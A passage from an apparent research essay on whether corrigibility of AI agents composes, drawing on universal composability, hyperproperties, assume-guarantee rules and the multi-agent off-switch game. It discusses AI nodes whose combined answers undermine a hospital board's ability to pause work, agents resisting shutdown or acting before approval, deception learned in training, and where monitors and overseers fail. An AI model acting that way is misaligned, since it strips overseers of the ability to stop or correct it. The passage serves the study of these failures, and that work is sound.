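To see the sum in numbers, suppose the city receives 200 bids of 20 bits each, which makes 4,000 commitments. If no environment can recognise a single commitment with an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion, then the total advantage against all the commitments is at most

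4,000 × 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in 275 million. The auction with ideal envelopes may itself differ slightly from an ideal auction. If that difference is at most 10⁻⁸, the two add up to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 73 million.

The bound for a single commitment has to hold against an environment with enough computing power to run the whole auction, since the new environment does so. The bound also has to be very small. If the advantage is 0.1% per commitment, the sum reaches 1 after 1,000 commitments, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the auction.

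### Why commitments need outside help

Canetti and Fischlin proved that no protocol between two parties alone can realise the envelope functionality, apart from protocols that are useless because even honest parties can't complete them. The proof uses the simulator against the protocol it is supposed to vindicate:

1. The environment secretly picks a random bit b and works out the messages that an honest committer would send for b. The adversary, controlling Alice, passes these messages to the honest auctioneer. When the commitment opens, the auctioneer gets b.
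2. In the ideal version, the simulator has to give the functionality a bit at the moment of commitment. It must be b almost every time, or the environment will notice when the commitment opens. The simulator can therefore work out b from the messages alone.
3. A dishonest auctioneer can run the same simulator on the messages of an honest Alice and read her bit before she opens it. With an ideal envelope, any guess would be right only half the time, so an environment can tell the two apart.

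A simulator therefore needs some power that real participants lack, and here that power can't be the ability to restart. In *Treading the Impossible*, Canetti extends the impossibility result to zero-knowledge proofs, joint coin tossing and several other tasks. The result no longer holds if additional parties help and a majority of all the participants are honest.

Two parties who want to run a protocol without helpers need a trusted set-up. The simplest is a common reference string, which someone draws at random from a specified distribution and gives to everyone before the protocol starts. In the ideal version, the simulator chooses the string and can plant a secret in it.

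Canetti and Fischlin's first protocol builds on a scheme by Moni Naor that other cryptographers had adapted. It uses a generator G, which stretches a random n-bit seed into 4n bits that look random, and a reference string σ of 4n random bits. To commit to 0, Alice picks a seed r and sends G(r). To commit to 1, she sends G(r) XOR σ. She opens the commitment by revealing the bit and r.

She could open the same message both ways only if σ = G(r₀) XOR G(r₁) for some seeds r₀ and r₁. There are 2²ⁿ pairs of seeds but 2⁴ⁿ possible strings, so a random σ has this form with probability at most 1 in 2²ⁿ. The simulator, however, can pick r₀ and r₁ first and compute σ from them. It then sends G(r₀) and later opens it as 0 with r₀ or as 1 with r₁, depending on Alice's real bit. No efficient program can tell this σ from a random one.

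The simulator must also be able to read commitments made by a dishonest Alice. Canetti and Fischlin therefore use a separate generator for each bit, each with a secret key that lets its holder recognise the generator's outputs. The simulator makes these keys along with the string, so it can tell whether a message commits to 0 or 1.

Whoever supplies the string in real life could also keep such secrets, and could then undermine the security of every protocol that relies on the string without being detected. Canetti describes an alternative in which participants register public keys with servers. Each participant has to trust only their own server to keep a key secret, and relies on the other servers only to make sure the keys they publish are properly formed.

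Taking the string from a natural source, such as sunspots or stock prices, would avoid having to trust a person. But most protocols' security proofs fail if the string's distribution changes even slightly. Commitments are possible with an imperfect source only if the source is unpredictable enough and can be described by a short, efficient program that the attacker knows.

### When components share something

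In the composition theorem, every run of π has its own memory and makes fresh random choices. This excludes many ordinary practices, such as a company using the same signing key for many conversations. The protocol with the string σ needs a new σ for each commitment, so with 128-bit seeds, the city's 4,000 commitments would use about two million random bits. If two commitments share one σ, copying becomes possible again.

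Canetti and Rabin prove a separate theorem for this situation in *Universal Composition with Joint State*. It lets designers analyse each session as if it had its own key or string, then replace the copies with a single shared one. The theorem applies only if the shared component behaves like many independent copies, and someone must prove this for each kind of component.

For signatures, it is enough to add the session number to each message before signing it. To sign a message m in session 7, the shared component signs the pair (7, m). In session 8, it accepts a signature only if the signed pair begins with 8. An attacker therefore can't reuse a signature from one session in another. This works only if every session has a unique number.

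Creating independent reference strings from a shared one takes more communication. Canetti and Rabin show that two parties can't stretch a t-bit string into an s-bit string unless each sends at least s − t bits. Protocols for particular tasks can avoid this communication. For example, Canetti and Fischlin's second commitment protocol can safely reuse one short string any number of times. Kuesters and Tuengerthal (2008) later identified problems and limitations in the original joint-state theorem and proved a more general one.

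A further difficulty arises when people outside the protocol use the same set-up. Canetti, Dodis and colleagues illustrate this with deniability in *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (2007). Suppose Alice proves something to Bob through a trusted party that talks only to the two of them. Bob can't later convince Carol that the conversation took place, because he could have made up anything he shows her. Now suppose Alice instead uses a zero-knowledge proof based on a published reference string. The record of that proof may convince Carol, since forging it would take a secret about the string that nobody has.

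The ordinary definition misses this because it lets the simulator choose the string, whereas Carol already knows the published one. Canetti and colleagues therefore give the environment direct access to the set-up, so the simulator must use the same string as everyone else. Under this stricter definition, commitments are again impossible with any set-up that only publishes information, but they become possible when it can also give participants private information, such as the secret key for a registered public key.

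Shared key directories, clocks and blockchains all raise the same issue, and the theory for them took a long time to settle. *Universal Composition with Global Subroutines* (Badertscher, Canetti and colleagues, 2020) found inaccuracies in the 2007 framework and showed how to handle shared components within the original universal composability framework. The designer analyses the protocol and the shared component as a single unit, and a new theorem then covers many protocols that use the same component.

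### Other ways to write the same idea

Even the basic theorem has needed repairs. *GNUC* (Hofheinz and Shoup, 2011) gives a counterexample to the version Canetti published in 2005. In it, a protocol P receives a bit from the adversary and outputs it, while a protocol P′ outputs the opposite bit. P′ is as secure as P, because a simulator can hide the difference by flipping the bit. A larger protocol then starts either P or P′, depending on a choice the simulator can't see. If P is replaced with P′, the larger protocol always runs P′. To hide the replacement, the simulator would have to flip the bit only when P′ is running in place of P, but it can't tell when that is.

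Hofheinz and Shoup write that their objections reveal flaws in how the framework was formalised, but no gaps in the security proofs of existing protocols. GNUC, their alternative, keeps the comparison with an ideal functionality but arranges components in a strict hierarchy. Each component's name determines which program it runs, and each program must declare which others it may call. If an adversary controls any subcomponent, the component above it also counts as corrupt, because controlling only the message-handling part of Bob's software is enough to send bids in his name.

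Constructive cryptography, developed by Ueli Maurer and others, describes a protocol as a way to build one resource from others, such as a secure channel from a shared key and a channel that guarantees who sent each message. A specification is the set of all resources with a desired property. A protocol is secure if every resource it can build from its starting resources belongs to that set.

Jost and Maurer use this approach in *Overcoming Impossibility Results in Composable Security using Interval-Wise Guarantees* to weaken what a simulator must do. They state separate guarantees for the periods before and after an event, such as the theft of a key, and the simulator doesn't have to be consistent from one period to the next. This gives a weaker kind of commitment that composes without a trusted set-up. Two people can use it to toss an unbiased coin over the telephone, though the result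 isn't strong enough to serve as a reference string. Jost and Maurer suggest that the impossibility results may be a main reason most new cryptographic research still relies on definitions that don't guarantee composition.

### What the theorem assumes about components

Canetti's theorem depends on several conditions, which the proof uses when one environment runs all the other components inside itself:

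- *Specified code.* Every honest participant runs a known program, so the new environment can run an exact copy of it. Participants may also misbehave, but Canetti models this by having the adversary send them a special instruction, and the protocol has to specify how they behave once they receive it.
- *Declared interfaces.* Only a protocol's main participants may exchange inputs and outputs with the outside. A subcomponent that passed information to another run through some other route would break the proof, because swapping one envelope could then affect the others directly. Canetti's 2018 version also requires each run to keep a directory of its components, so that the simulator can tell which run a component belongs to.
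- *Bounded computation.* Every program must finish within a number of steps that is polynomial in the security parameter, which ensures that a single efficient program can run the whole system.

Canetti gives an example in which the theorem fails without the last condition. It uses numbered sets of passwords like those of Goldreich and Krawczyk. An ideal functionality with unlimited computing power announces a random set number, then accepts one string and the number of any set. If the string is a password from the announced set, the functionality outputs "success". Otherwise, it returns a password from the set the caller named. An efficient protocol can imitate a single session by returning a random string, since the environment can't distinguish that string from a password and can't find a password that would succeed. But with two sessions, a caller can request a password from the second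 session's set in the first session, then submit it to the second. The ideal functionality then outputs "success", but the efficient protocol doesn't, because it can't recognise passwords.

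## What conditions would corrigibility have to meet to compose?

If nodes met a definition of corrigibility like Canetti's definition of security, his theorem would supply the amplification premise, and nobody would have to examine each new tree separately. No published work seems to have attempted this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) names universal composability as one of the models that make cryptographic proofs possible and finds nothing comparable for AI agents. Researchers would need a formal language for what agents do, a model of what attackers can do, and theorems that turn proofs about components into a proof about the system. Another survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), finds no general method for verifying multi-agent systems part by part.

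*MAGIQ* (2026) is the closest direct use of Canetti's framework. It defines an ideal functionality, a simulator and an environment for a protocol that governs AI agents. The proof concerns the messages that a user, the agents and a provider exchange. Agents could follow such a protocol exactly and still deliver the hospital's plan, so the translation below is an inference from the cryptography, not an established result.

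### From protocols to nodes

| In universal composability | In a tree of queries |
|---|---|
| Protocol | One node answering one query |
| Environment | The rest of the tree, the user, and the people and machines that act on the answer |
| Adversary | Anyone who can plant text in what the node reads |
| Ideal functionality | An imagined trusted party that guarantees the user's control |
| Simulator | A program that reproduces the attacker's effects using only what the trusted party allows |
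| Advantage | How reliably anything outside could tell the real node from the trusted party |

A composable definition of corrigibility has to hold in every environment. A node's environment includes its asker, so the definition has to hold even when the asker's subquery works against the user. The definition used so far, that a corrigible node is honest and cooperative towards its asker, doesn't meet this condition. The node that chose the hospital's precautions served its asker well, but the subquery it received worked against the user. A composable definition would count that as a failure, so it has to specify that the node protects the control of someone other than the asker, which in the hospital is the board.

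"Every environment" also needs limits. Abadi and Lamport (1994) point out in *Open Systems in TLA* that no system behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough. If someone bribes the board or cuts its telephone lines, no node can keep the board in control. Cryptographers exclude environments with unlimited computing power. A definition for the hospital could assume that the board's messages arrive within an hour and that its members vote as they think best.

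### A trusted party for the board's control

An ideal functionality for correct answers would be a program that receives "Plan the move" and returns a good plan. Nobody can write that program, and if we could, we would not need the tree. By contrast, a board controls a project with a few commands that mean roughly the same thing for any project.

Some published designs already separate control from the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* constructs a corrigible version of nearly any goal, and Nayebi separates the control terms from the task reward. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, 2026) defines security games for AI agents and proves that a designer can soundly treat helpfulness and harmlessness as separate modules.

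For the hospital, we can imagine the trusted party as an incorruptible project office that all work must pass through:

1. *Propose.* Anyone may submit a plan. The office records it, together with the subqueries and answers behind it, and passes it to the board.
2. *Proceed.* The office releases each weekend's work only if the board has approved the plan and has not stopped it.
3. *Stop.* When the board orders a pause or cancels the move, the office releases no more work. Within 24 hours, every ward has a working records system, and stopping costs at most 1% of the budget.
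4. *Inspect.* The board may read the whole record at any time.
5. *Correct.* The board may change any part of the plan. The office then withdraws approval from every later step that depended on the old version.
6. *Authority.* The office ignores any message that would change who gives these commands or what they do, unless the board sent it.

The third rule needs its limits on time and cost. Without them, the hospital's plan would pass, because the board could still vote for a pause and the work would stop. With them, an environment can easily tell the plan apart from the trusted party. It has the board order a pause on the third weekend, waits a day, and outputs 1 if any ward lacks a working system. It never outputs 1 with the trusted party but always does with the real plan, since the old system's licence has expired and the new system displays doses incorrectly, so its advantage is 1.

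The designers still had to think of those limits, but they only have to get the rules right once, whereas Christiano's remedy of wording subqueries carefully has to work at every node.

The comparison with a trusted party also allows harmless information to be shared. A complete list of what could interrupt the move would help someone who wanted to obstruct the board, but giving an accurate list isn't a violation, because the office would pass on the same list and still enforce a pause. Carrying out measures that make a pause slow or expensive is still a violation.

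### Where the translation breaks

Canetti's proof needs an environment that can run copies of the other components, and *MAGIQ*'s simulator has the honest parties' code. This step still works for trained models, because they are programs that anyone with the weights can run. It doesn't work for the people in the tree and in the hospital, who have no code to copy. Even for models, there is no proof that a single node stays close to the trusted party in every environment, which the argument needs as its starting point. Cryptographers derive such proofs from a short specification and an assumption that some problem is hard to solve. Nobody wrote a model's weights to a specification, so developers have to rely on testing.

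Testing can't establish bounds as tight as the theorem needs. For a tree of a million nodes to stay within 1% of the ideal, each node's advantage has to be at most one in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that a node fails no more often than this on randomly drawn queries takes about 300 million tests without a failure. Even that is weak evidence of how the node handles queries designed to make it fail.

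*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) avoids the problem by proving guarantees about the tools through which agents act. If isolation prevents an agent from acting in any other way, the guarantees hold whatever its weights. The method combines guarantees one module at a time, although components that share resources need more general forms of composition. In the hospital, a checked tool could block the ending of the old licence without the board's consent. It would be harder for the tool to detect that an ordinary supplier contract makes a pause too expensive.

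A different difficulty is that nodes with shared weights can fail on the same input. The definition takes the worst case over all environments, and an environment can contain other copies of the same model. An attacker can experiment on those copies until one fails, then plant the same input where the node will read it. If the search succeeds, the node's advantage is close to 1, and so is that of every other copy. The weights resemble a reference string that everyone shares, so the definition has to give the environment access to them from the start. The errors can still be summed, because the sum doesn't assume that nodes fail independently. If each of 85 nodes fails at most 0.1% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 8.5%.

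The third break concerns differences that an overseer can't detect. In cryptography, a difference that no efficient environment can detect is harmless, because anyone it harmed would be part of an environment that detects it. In the hospital, the nurse who noticed the wrong doses is also part of the environment, but the board needed to know about them before it approved the plan. If a node is more capable than its overseer, its answer may pass every test the overseer can devise and still fail in practice.

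### An overseer that knows what the node knows

Christiano has proposed a property called ascription universality that would close this gap. Roughly, a question-answering system A is universal if it is at least as well informed as any computation C it must oversee. No fixed system could be as well informed as every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated one. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems, A[C], each adapted to a particular C and ideally only slightly more powerful than it.

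To find out what A[C] believes, one asks it. A node might not answer honestly, so Christiano counts any beliefs that somebody could reasonably ascribe to it, for example by treating its behaviour as an attempt to reach some goal. He then compares the two sets of beliefs from an observer's point of view. Let 𝔼 be the observer's expectations, 𝔼₁ those of A[C] and 𝔼₂ those ascribed to C. A[C] dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about 𝔼₁ and 𝔼₂,

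𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ].

In words, the observer's best guess is still whatever A[C] seems to believe, no matter what the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose X is the cost of a pause on the third weekend. The overseer estimates $20,000, while the node's calculations imply $2 million. If learning both figures would make the observer suspect that the node knows of a penalty clause the overseer missed, the overseer doesn't dominate the node. To dominate it, the overseer would have to find and understand the clause, and its own estimate would then be about $2 million.

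Christiano gives the example of a computation that designs a computer with a hidden back door. If the back door is going to work, A[C] will know about it. He also wants the property to cover "beliefs" that arise by selection among the messages in a very large group, even if no member holds them.

A universal tree could then check its own work. In Christiano's sketch, the first query is to find the best argument that a piece of the tree's work is problematic, and the second is to decide whether the work is problematic in light of that argument. Because the second query has a yes-or-no answer, the tree can attempt it three times and take the majority answer, which is much harder to do for a task like "Plan the move".

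Christiano raises many of the difficulties himself. He hasn't defined a "reasonable" way of ascribing beliefs, except that the ascription must not do the hard reasoning itself. Whether a system counts as universal also depends on the observer's beliefs. If Google's engineers judge their system to be universal, they can conclude that it serves its users reasonably well, but a user with different beliefs might disagree.

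Meta-execution makes this worse because it loses any knowledge that people can use only on large inputs, so the tree isn't universal for an observer who has that knowledge. One could judge the tree from the viewpoint of someone without the knowledge, but would then have to show that this viewpoint is good enough. Christiano saw that this might beg the question, although he thought it was probably all right.

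He was most worried about computations that work well for reasons nobody can explain. Hubinger pointed out that distillation adds a further problem. A model might search for ways to deceive people during training and keep only the resulting habits. Nobody would then attribute the search to the finished model, so the overseer has to know as much as the whole training process.

Universality also doesn't ensure that an overseer uses what it knows, because a query still has to bring that knowledge out. The hospital's top node could have worked out the downsides of a pause, but nobody had asked it to.

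### Would it have stopped?

Computer scientists call the record of one execution of a system a trace, or run. Let T be the set of all runs that a system can produce. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines two kinds of property:

- A *trace property* P is a set of acceptable runs. The system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, that is, if every run is acceptable on its own.
- A *hyperproperty* H is a set of acceptable sets of runs. The system satisfies it if T ∈ H, so whether one run is acceptable may depend on which others are possible.

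According to Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" in 2008, though researchers in many fields had studied such properties long before. Noninterference is a standard example, and *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) notes that it isn't a trace property. Checking whether secret inputs affect public outputs requires comparing runs with different secrets.

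"Whenever the board orders a pause, the work stops" is a trace property. However, a system could satisfy it by making sure the board never orders a pause, since no run would then contain a disobeyed order. "The work would have stopped if the board had said so" is a stronger requirement. For every moment in every run, there must be another possible run that is identical up to that moment and in which the board then orders a pause, and the work must stop in every such run. Because this requirement compares runs, it is a hyperproperty.

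Connecting a component to others usually removes some of its possible runs, because the others limit what it can do. A trace property still holds afterwards, because if every run in a set is acceptable, so is every run in any subset. A property that requires certain runs to exist may no longer hold. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that adding suitable runs can repair any violation of generalised noninterference, the condition that failed to compose for McCullough's two machines. By the same reasoning, removing runs can cause a violation, as happened when the machines were connected.

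Two nodes could do the same to the hospital's board. Suppose one negotiates a supplier contract that accepts changes until noon on Friday, and another arranges for the latest test results to reach the board on Friday evening. Under either arrangement alone, the board could still stop that weekend's work if the results were bad. With only the contract, the results could arrive on Thursday, and with only the reporting schedule, the supplier could accept changes on Saturday. With both in place, the results always reach the board too late for it to pause the work in response.

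Reading logs is also not enough to check such a property. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) notes that analysing single runs in isolation can't establish a hyperproperty. If nobody tried to stop a move, its log doesn't show whether the system would have stopped. A tester who can save an AI system's state could restart it from the same point with a stop command added, and compare the two runs.

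*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines security for AI agents by matching each of an agent's runs with a run of a reference agent. The agent is secure if, whenever an observer can tell two of its runs apart, the observer can also tell the matching reference runs apart. In one example, the agent reads an email containing an attacker's instructions, and in the matching run the reference agent reads a meeting request. As in Canetti's framework, security is relative to an accepted standard, which may itself reveal something.

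Hyperproperties can compose if someone proves suitable rules. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) gives such rules for programs that terminate, with computer-checked proofs. *Hypercontracts* (2021) takes a method in which each component guarantees certain behavior under certain conditions and extends it to arbitrary hyperproperties.

### Promises that depend on one another

That method, assume-guarantee reasoning, gives each component an assumption A about its environment and a guarantee G about its own behaviour. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies a version of it to an agent's use of tools. In this version, A and G are sets of behaviours, and the agent fulfils its contract if each of its behaviours is in G or outside A. For example, an agent guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid authorisation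 information. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes adapting this method to agents with unpredictable outputs as an open challenge.

In the hospital, the node choosing precautions could guarantee that none of its measures hinders the board, assuming that its subquery says which decisions belong to the board. The node above would have to guarantee that. Such promises easily become circular, because, as Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport explain in *Composing Specifications*, each component is part of the others' environments. A simple rule for combining them, which *A Logical View of Composition* examines, is:

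- Component 1 guarantees M₁ if M₂ holds.
- Component 2 guarantees M₂ if M₁ holds.
- Therefore, when they run together, both M₁ and M₂ hold.

The rule isn't sound in general. Suppose a planner promises to send a draft eventually if the reviewer eventually sends comments, and the reviewer promises to send comments eventually if the planner eventually sends a draft. If both wait forever, neither has broken its promise, but no draft or comments are ever sent.

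Under some further conditions, the rule is sound for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Suppose the planner and the reviewer each promise not to block the board's access to the records as long as the other hasn't. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* requires each guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption, so neither component can be the first to break its promise. Both behave properly at the first step, so both do at the second, and so on. It would be too weak for each to promise only that "if the other never blocks access, I won't either", because the planner could block access on Monday and be excused when the reviewer blocks it on Tuesday.

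A deadline can turn an open-ended promise into a safety property. No finite record can refute "The wards will have a working system eventually", but a 24-hour record can refute the version in the project office's third rule. Deadlines don't cover everything the board needs, though. According to *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025), every hyperproperty combines a requirement that bad things don't happen with a requirement that good things do. The requirement that a run with a pause always be possible is of the second kind, so the result about safety properties doesn't apply to it.

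Circular reasoning has another limit. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* shows that rules of this kind that never prove anything false also fail to prove some true things. A tree of nodes might therefore be corrigible even if these rules cannot prove it from the nodes' promises.

A component's guarantee also covers only what it specifies. Spera stresses that in the three-capability example, no component violates its guarantee, but the forbidden capability appears anyway. The example includes a step that needs several earlier results at once, and Spera found such steps in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools.

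*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) applies compositional proof to supervised teams of AI agents. The main theorem, which a computer has checked, shows that a hierarchy meets its overall specification if each component and each connection between components meets local conditions. The agents may propose anything, because a gate checks every change. In one example, two agents share a budget of 10, and their supervisor signs only totals of up to 5. The first agent spends 2 and the supervisor signs, which also gives the second agent permission to act alone. The second agent then spends 6, bringing the total to 8, which is within the budget but more than the supervisor would have signed. Gopinath hasn't yet shown that a real distributed system would match the model.

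### Seven conditions

The closest published list is in *CONTINUITY* (2026), which gives five conditions sufficient for combining security controls in a pipeline of AI components. Those conditions cover authority and data, but not whether a plan leaves people able to stop it. The list below draws on *CONTINUITY* and the cryptographic results, but no theorem shows that the listed conditions are sufficient for corrigibility.

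1. *A definition that covers every environment.* Within stated limits, a node must protect the user's control whatever its asker, its documents and the other nodes do. Cooperation with the asker isn't enough.
2. *A preserved path for stop and correction signals.* The signals must reach everything that is still running, including people and machines carrying out a plan, within a fixed time and at a limited cost. Subqueries must carry the user's right to intervene down the tree. *CONTINUITY* has a similar rule, that any change to security-critical information along the pipeline needs an independently verified justification.
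3. *Answers that inform but do not command.* A node may report that a single vote would save time, but its answer must not authorise the vote. In *CONTINUITY*, authority can grow only through a separate, authenticated grant, and untrusted data stays untrusted as it passes from one component to the next.
4. *A bounded sum of errors.* If each of n nodes is within ε of the ideal in every environment, the total error is at most nε. This requires a limit on n as well as on ε. The fixed budget in meta-execution provides one.
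5. *Limited shared failure.* The sum holds even if nodes fail together, but the value of a check depends on the checker noticing what the planner missed. If 1% of plans have a serious flaw and the reviewer misses a tenth of the flaws, 0.1% of plans get through with one. If the reviewer is a copy of the planner and misses nine-tenths, 0.9% do.
6. *A check on the recombined result.* Two acceptable answers can together remove the board's last chance to pause, so somebody has to examine the whole plan. The project office's rules make this more manageable. Instead of examining 161,700 sets of three precautions, a checker can simulate a pause after each of the eight weekends and see what it costs. The simulation has to model the contracts, licences and meetings accurately enough to show the problem.
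7. *Inheritance by new agents.* Any agent that the system creates must meet the same conditions, including software that keeps running after the tree has given its answer. Inspecting agents afterwards is not a reliable substitute. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The system therefore has to control how new agents come into being and who can alter them.

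## Do formal models of corrigible agents compose?

Researchers have proved results about formal models simpler than a tree of nodes. In these models, an agent either acts or asks a person first. The models define corrigibility exactly, so researchers can work out how adding a second agent affects it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017. An agent has an action in mind but doesn't know its value, u, to the person it serves, and u may be negative. The agent has three choices:

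- *Act*, which is worth u.
- *Wait* for approval, after which the person either allows the action or switches the agent off.
- *Switch itself off*, which is worth 0.

The agent and the person receive the same payoff, so the agent has no selfish reason to keep running. It is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either of the other choices.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to shut down the hospital's old records system this weekend. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this would be worth 10 units to the hospital and a 40% chance that it would do 10 units of harm. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units on average. If the director knows which outcome would occur and always decides correctly, waiting for the director's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units on average, because the director blocks the action when it would do harm. The agent therefore has the same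 reason to defer as a node that treats its estimate of the user's values as a guess, as long as the person it defers to knows something it doesn't.

People make mistakes, so in the model a person approves an action worth u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where β measures how error-prone they are. With β = 1, they approve an action worth 3 units about 95% of the time, but also approve one that does 1 unit of harm about 27% of the time. As β approaches 0, they stop making mistakes, and as it grows, their chance of approving any action approaches 50%.

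Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when an agent waits for such a person. If the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean µ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible if and only if

|µ| ≤ σ²/2β.

With σ = β = 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects the action to be worth 0.4 waits, one that expects 0.6 acts, and one that expects −0.6 switches itself off. Doubling the agent's uncertainty σ quadruples the limit, and doubling β halves it.

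The game has two well-known weaknesses. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the game assumes an agent that already tries to maximise the person's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. Garber and colleagues also showed that private information can lead even an agent with the right aims to resist shutdown, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes. Private information is normal in a tree of queries, where each node may have read things that its overseer hasn't.

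### Adding a second agent

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents, who all choose between acting, waiting and switching off at the same moment. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. They consider equilibria in which nobody chooses at random, and define corrigibility at two levels:

- An agent is *individually corrigible* if, when all the other agents are off, it finds waiting at least as good as acting or switching off.
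- A group is *corrigible* if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every Nash equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other choices.

They illustrate the difference with two countries whose AI systems watch for cyberattacks. Both systems detect a weakness in the world's undersea cables, and each can respond at once or wait for its government. The table gives the payoff to country A's system, then to country B's.

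| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so A is individually corrigible, and by symmetry so is B. Both systems waiting is an equilibrium, in which coordinated diplomacy gives each country 6. Both acting is also an equilibrium, because if one system acts, the other gets 3 for acting and only 2 for waiting. The group is therefore incorrigible, although each system would wait if it were alone.

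These payoffs don't make a bad outcome inevitable. If A thinks B will act with probability q, acting is worth 4 − q to A and waiting is worth 6 − 4q, so A should act only if q is above two-thirds. The danger comes from developers who build in pessimistic assumptions about the other country. The countries are also rivals, while the nodes of a tree need not be. Agrawal and colleagues offer the example for intuition, and in their main model the human and all the agents share the same payoff.

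### When the effects add up, and when they don't

The main model has two agents. The outcome is worth u₁ if only agent 1 acts, u₂ if only agent 2 acts, and f(u₁, u₂) if both do. The agents may hold different beliefs about these values. The human knows the true values but makes mistakes, and chooses among the options the agents leave open. If both agents wait, the human can allow both actions, either one alone, or neither.

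Corrigibility composes when the agents' effects add up, i.e. f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂. This might be roughly true if one agent proposed a new canteen menu and the other a new records system. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case an agent that is corrigible alone stays corrigible whatever the other does, so a group of such agents is corrigible. If both agents strictly prefer waiting when alone, the only equilibrium is for both to wait. The theorem holds for any number of agents and any distribution of beliefs whose averages exist.

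It works because the human's decision splits into two. Allowing the menu adds u₁ whether or not the records system goes ahead, so the human is equally likely to allow it in both cases. Agent 2's contribution is therefore the same for each of agent 1's choices and doesn't affect how they compare.

For other kinds of joint effect, Agrawal and colleagues use the marginal contribution of agent 1, which is what its action adds when agent 2 is already acting:

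z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

If agent 2 acts, agent 1 is corrigible exactly when it would be corrigible in the single-agent game with an action worth z. Two cases with σ = β = 1 show how this can fail:

- *A small bonus for acting together.* Let f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂ + 0.15, so that z = u₁ + 0.15. If agent 1 expects u₁ to be 0.4, it waits when alone, because the limit is 0.5. When agent 2 acts, the mean of z is 0.55, which is over the limit, so agent 1 acts too.
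- *A weighted average.* Let f(u₁, u₂) = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, so that z = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Suppose agent 1's beliefs about the two values are independent, with means of 0.4 and −0.1. Both means are well within 0.5. But z has a mean of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 and a variance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, which gives a limit of 0.32/2 = 0.16. Agent 1 again prefers to act.

In the bonus case, if agent 2 also expects 0.4 from its own action, it reasons the same way, and both acting is an equilibrium. In the weighted-average case, an agent 2 with the same beliefs as agent 1 would respond to agent 1's action by waiting, since its marginal contribution has a mean of −0.30 and a limit of 0.36. Both acting is therefore not an equilibrium with these numbers, but agent 1 would still stop waiting if it expected agent 2 to act.

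Under the non-compositionality theorem, there are joint effects and beliefs for which each agent is corrigible on its own but both waiting is not the unique equilibrium. The joint effect can be a constant bonus or penalty, or a weighted sum with suitable weights. When Agrawal and colleagues plot the equilibria for the 0.4 and 0.6 weights with shared beliefs, the agents sometimes switch themselves off rather than wait or rush ahead, and for some beliefs there is no equilibrium without random choices.

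Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because slight deviations can break it, but this is true only for agents near the limit. With σ = β = 1, an agent with a mean between −0.35 and 0.35 stays within the limit after a shift of 0.15 in either direction. A designer who could bound how far the joint effect departs from a plain sum could require a matching margin from each agent, much as cryptographers allow for small errors. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems to be approximately additive. This would be hard to achieve in the hospital, where the supplier contract and the reporting schedule did harm only in combination.

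### What the game leaves out

When the agents and the human have the same payoff, these failures depend on human error. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the payoffs are certain and the human is perfectly rational, waiting is weakly dominant for any f, meaning no other choice ever does better. If agent 2 acts, for example, agent 1 gets f(u₁, u₂) by acting and u₂ by switching off. By waiting, it gets the larger of these, because the human picks the better option. Uncertain payoffs don't change this, because the average of the larger of two values is never below the larger of their averages.

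Helping the human decide well is therefore a partial remedy. If β falls from 1 to 0.5, the limits in the two worked cases double to 1 and 0.32, and agent 1 waits in both. However, the model keeps β fixed as the number of agents grows. With ten agents waiting, the human chooses among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a real person would probably make more mistakes than with two agents.

The agents in the game also choose simultaneously, whereas the nodes answering subqueries in a tree return their answers to a common asker instead of acting on them, so the asker can compare two proposals and hold one back. If the two cyberdefence systems reported to one superior who had to approve every response, neither would need to fear the other moving first. Agrawal and colleagues leave hierarchies, communication and sequential moves to future work, and note that these could help agents coordinate or let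 them manipulate one another. They also assume that each agent knows what the other believes, while a node in a tree may not know that the other nodes exist.

A more serious gap is that the game ends once the human has decided. The hospital's director and board approved the plan before anyone carried it out, so the system did wait, in the game's terms. Even if every node had been proven to wait for approval, the plan would still have become hard to stop. The human in the game also knows the true value of every option, and the board did not.

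### Agents that don't know which game they are in

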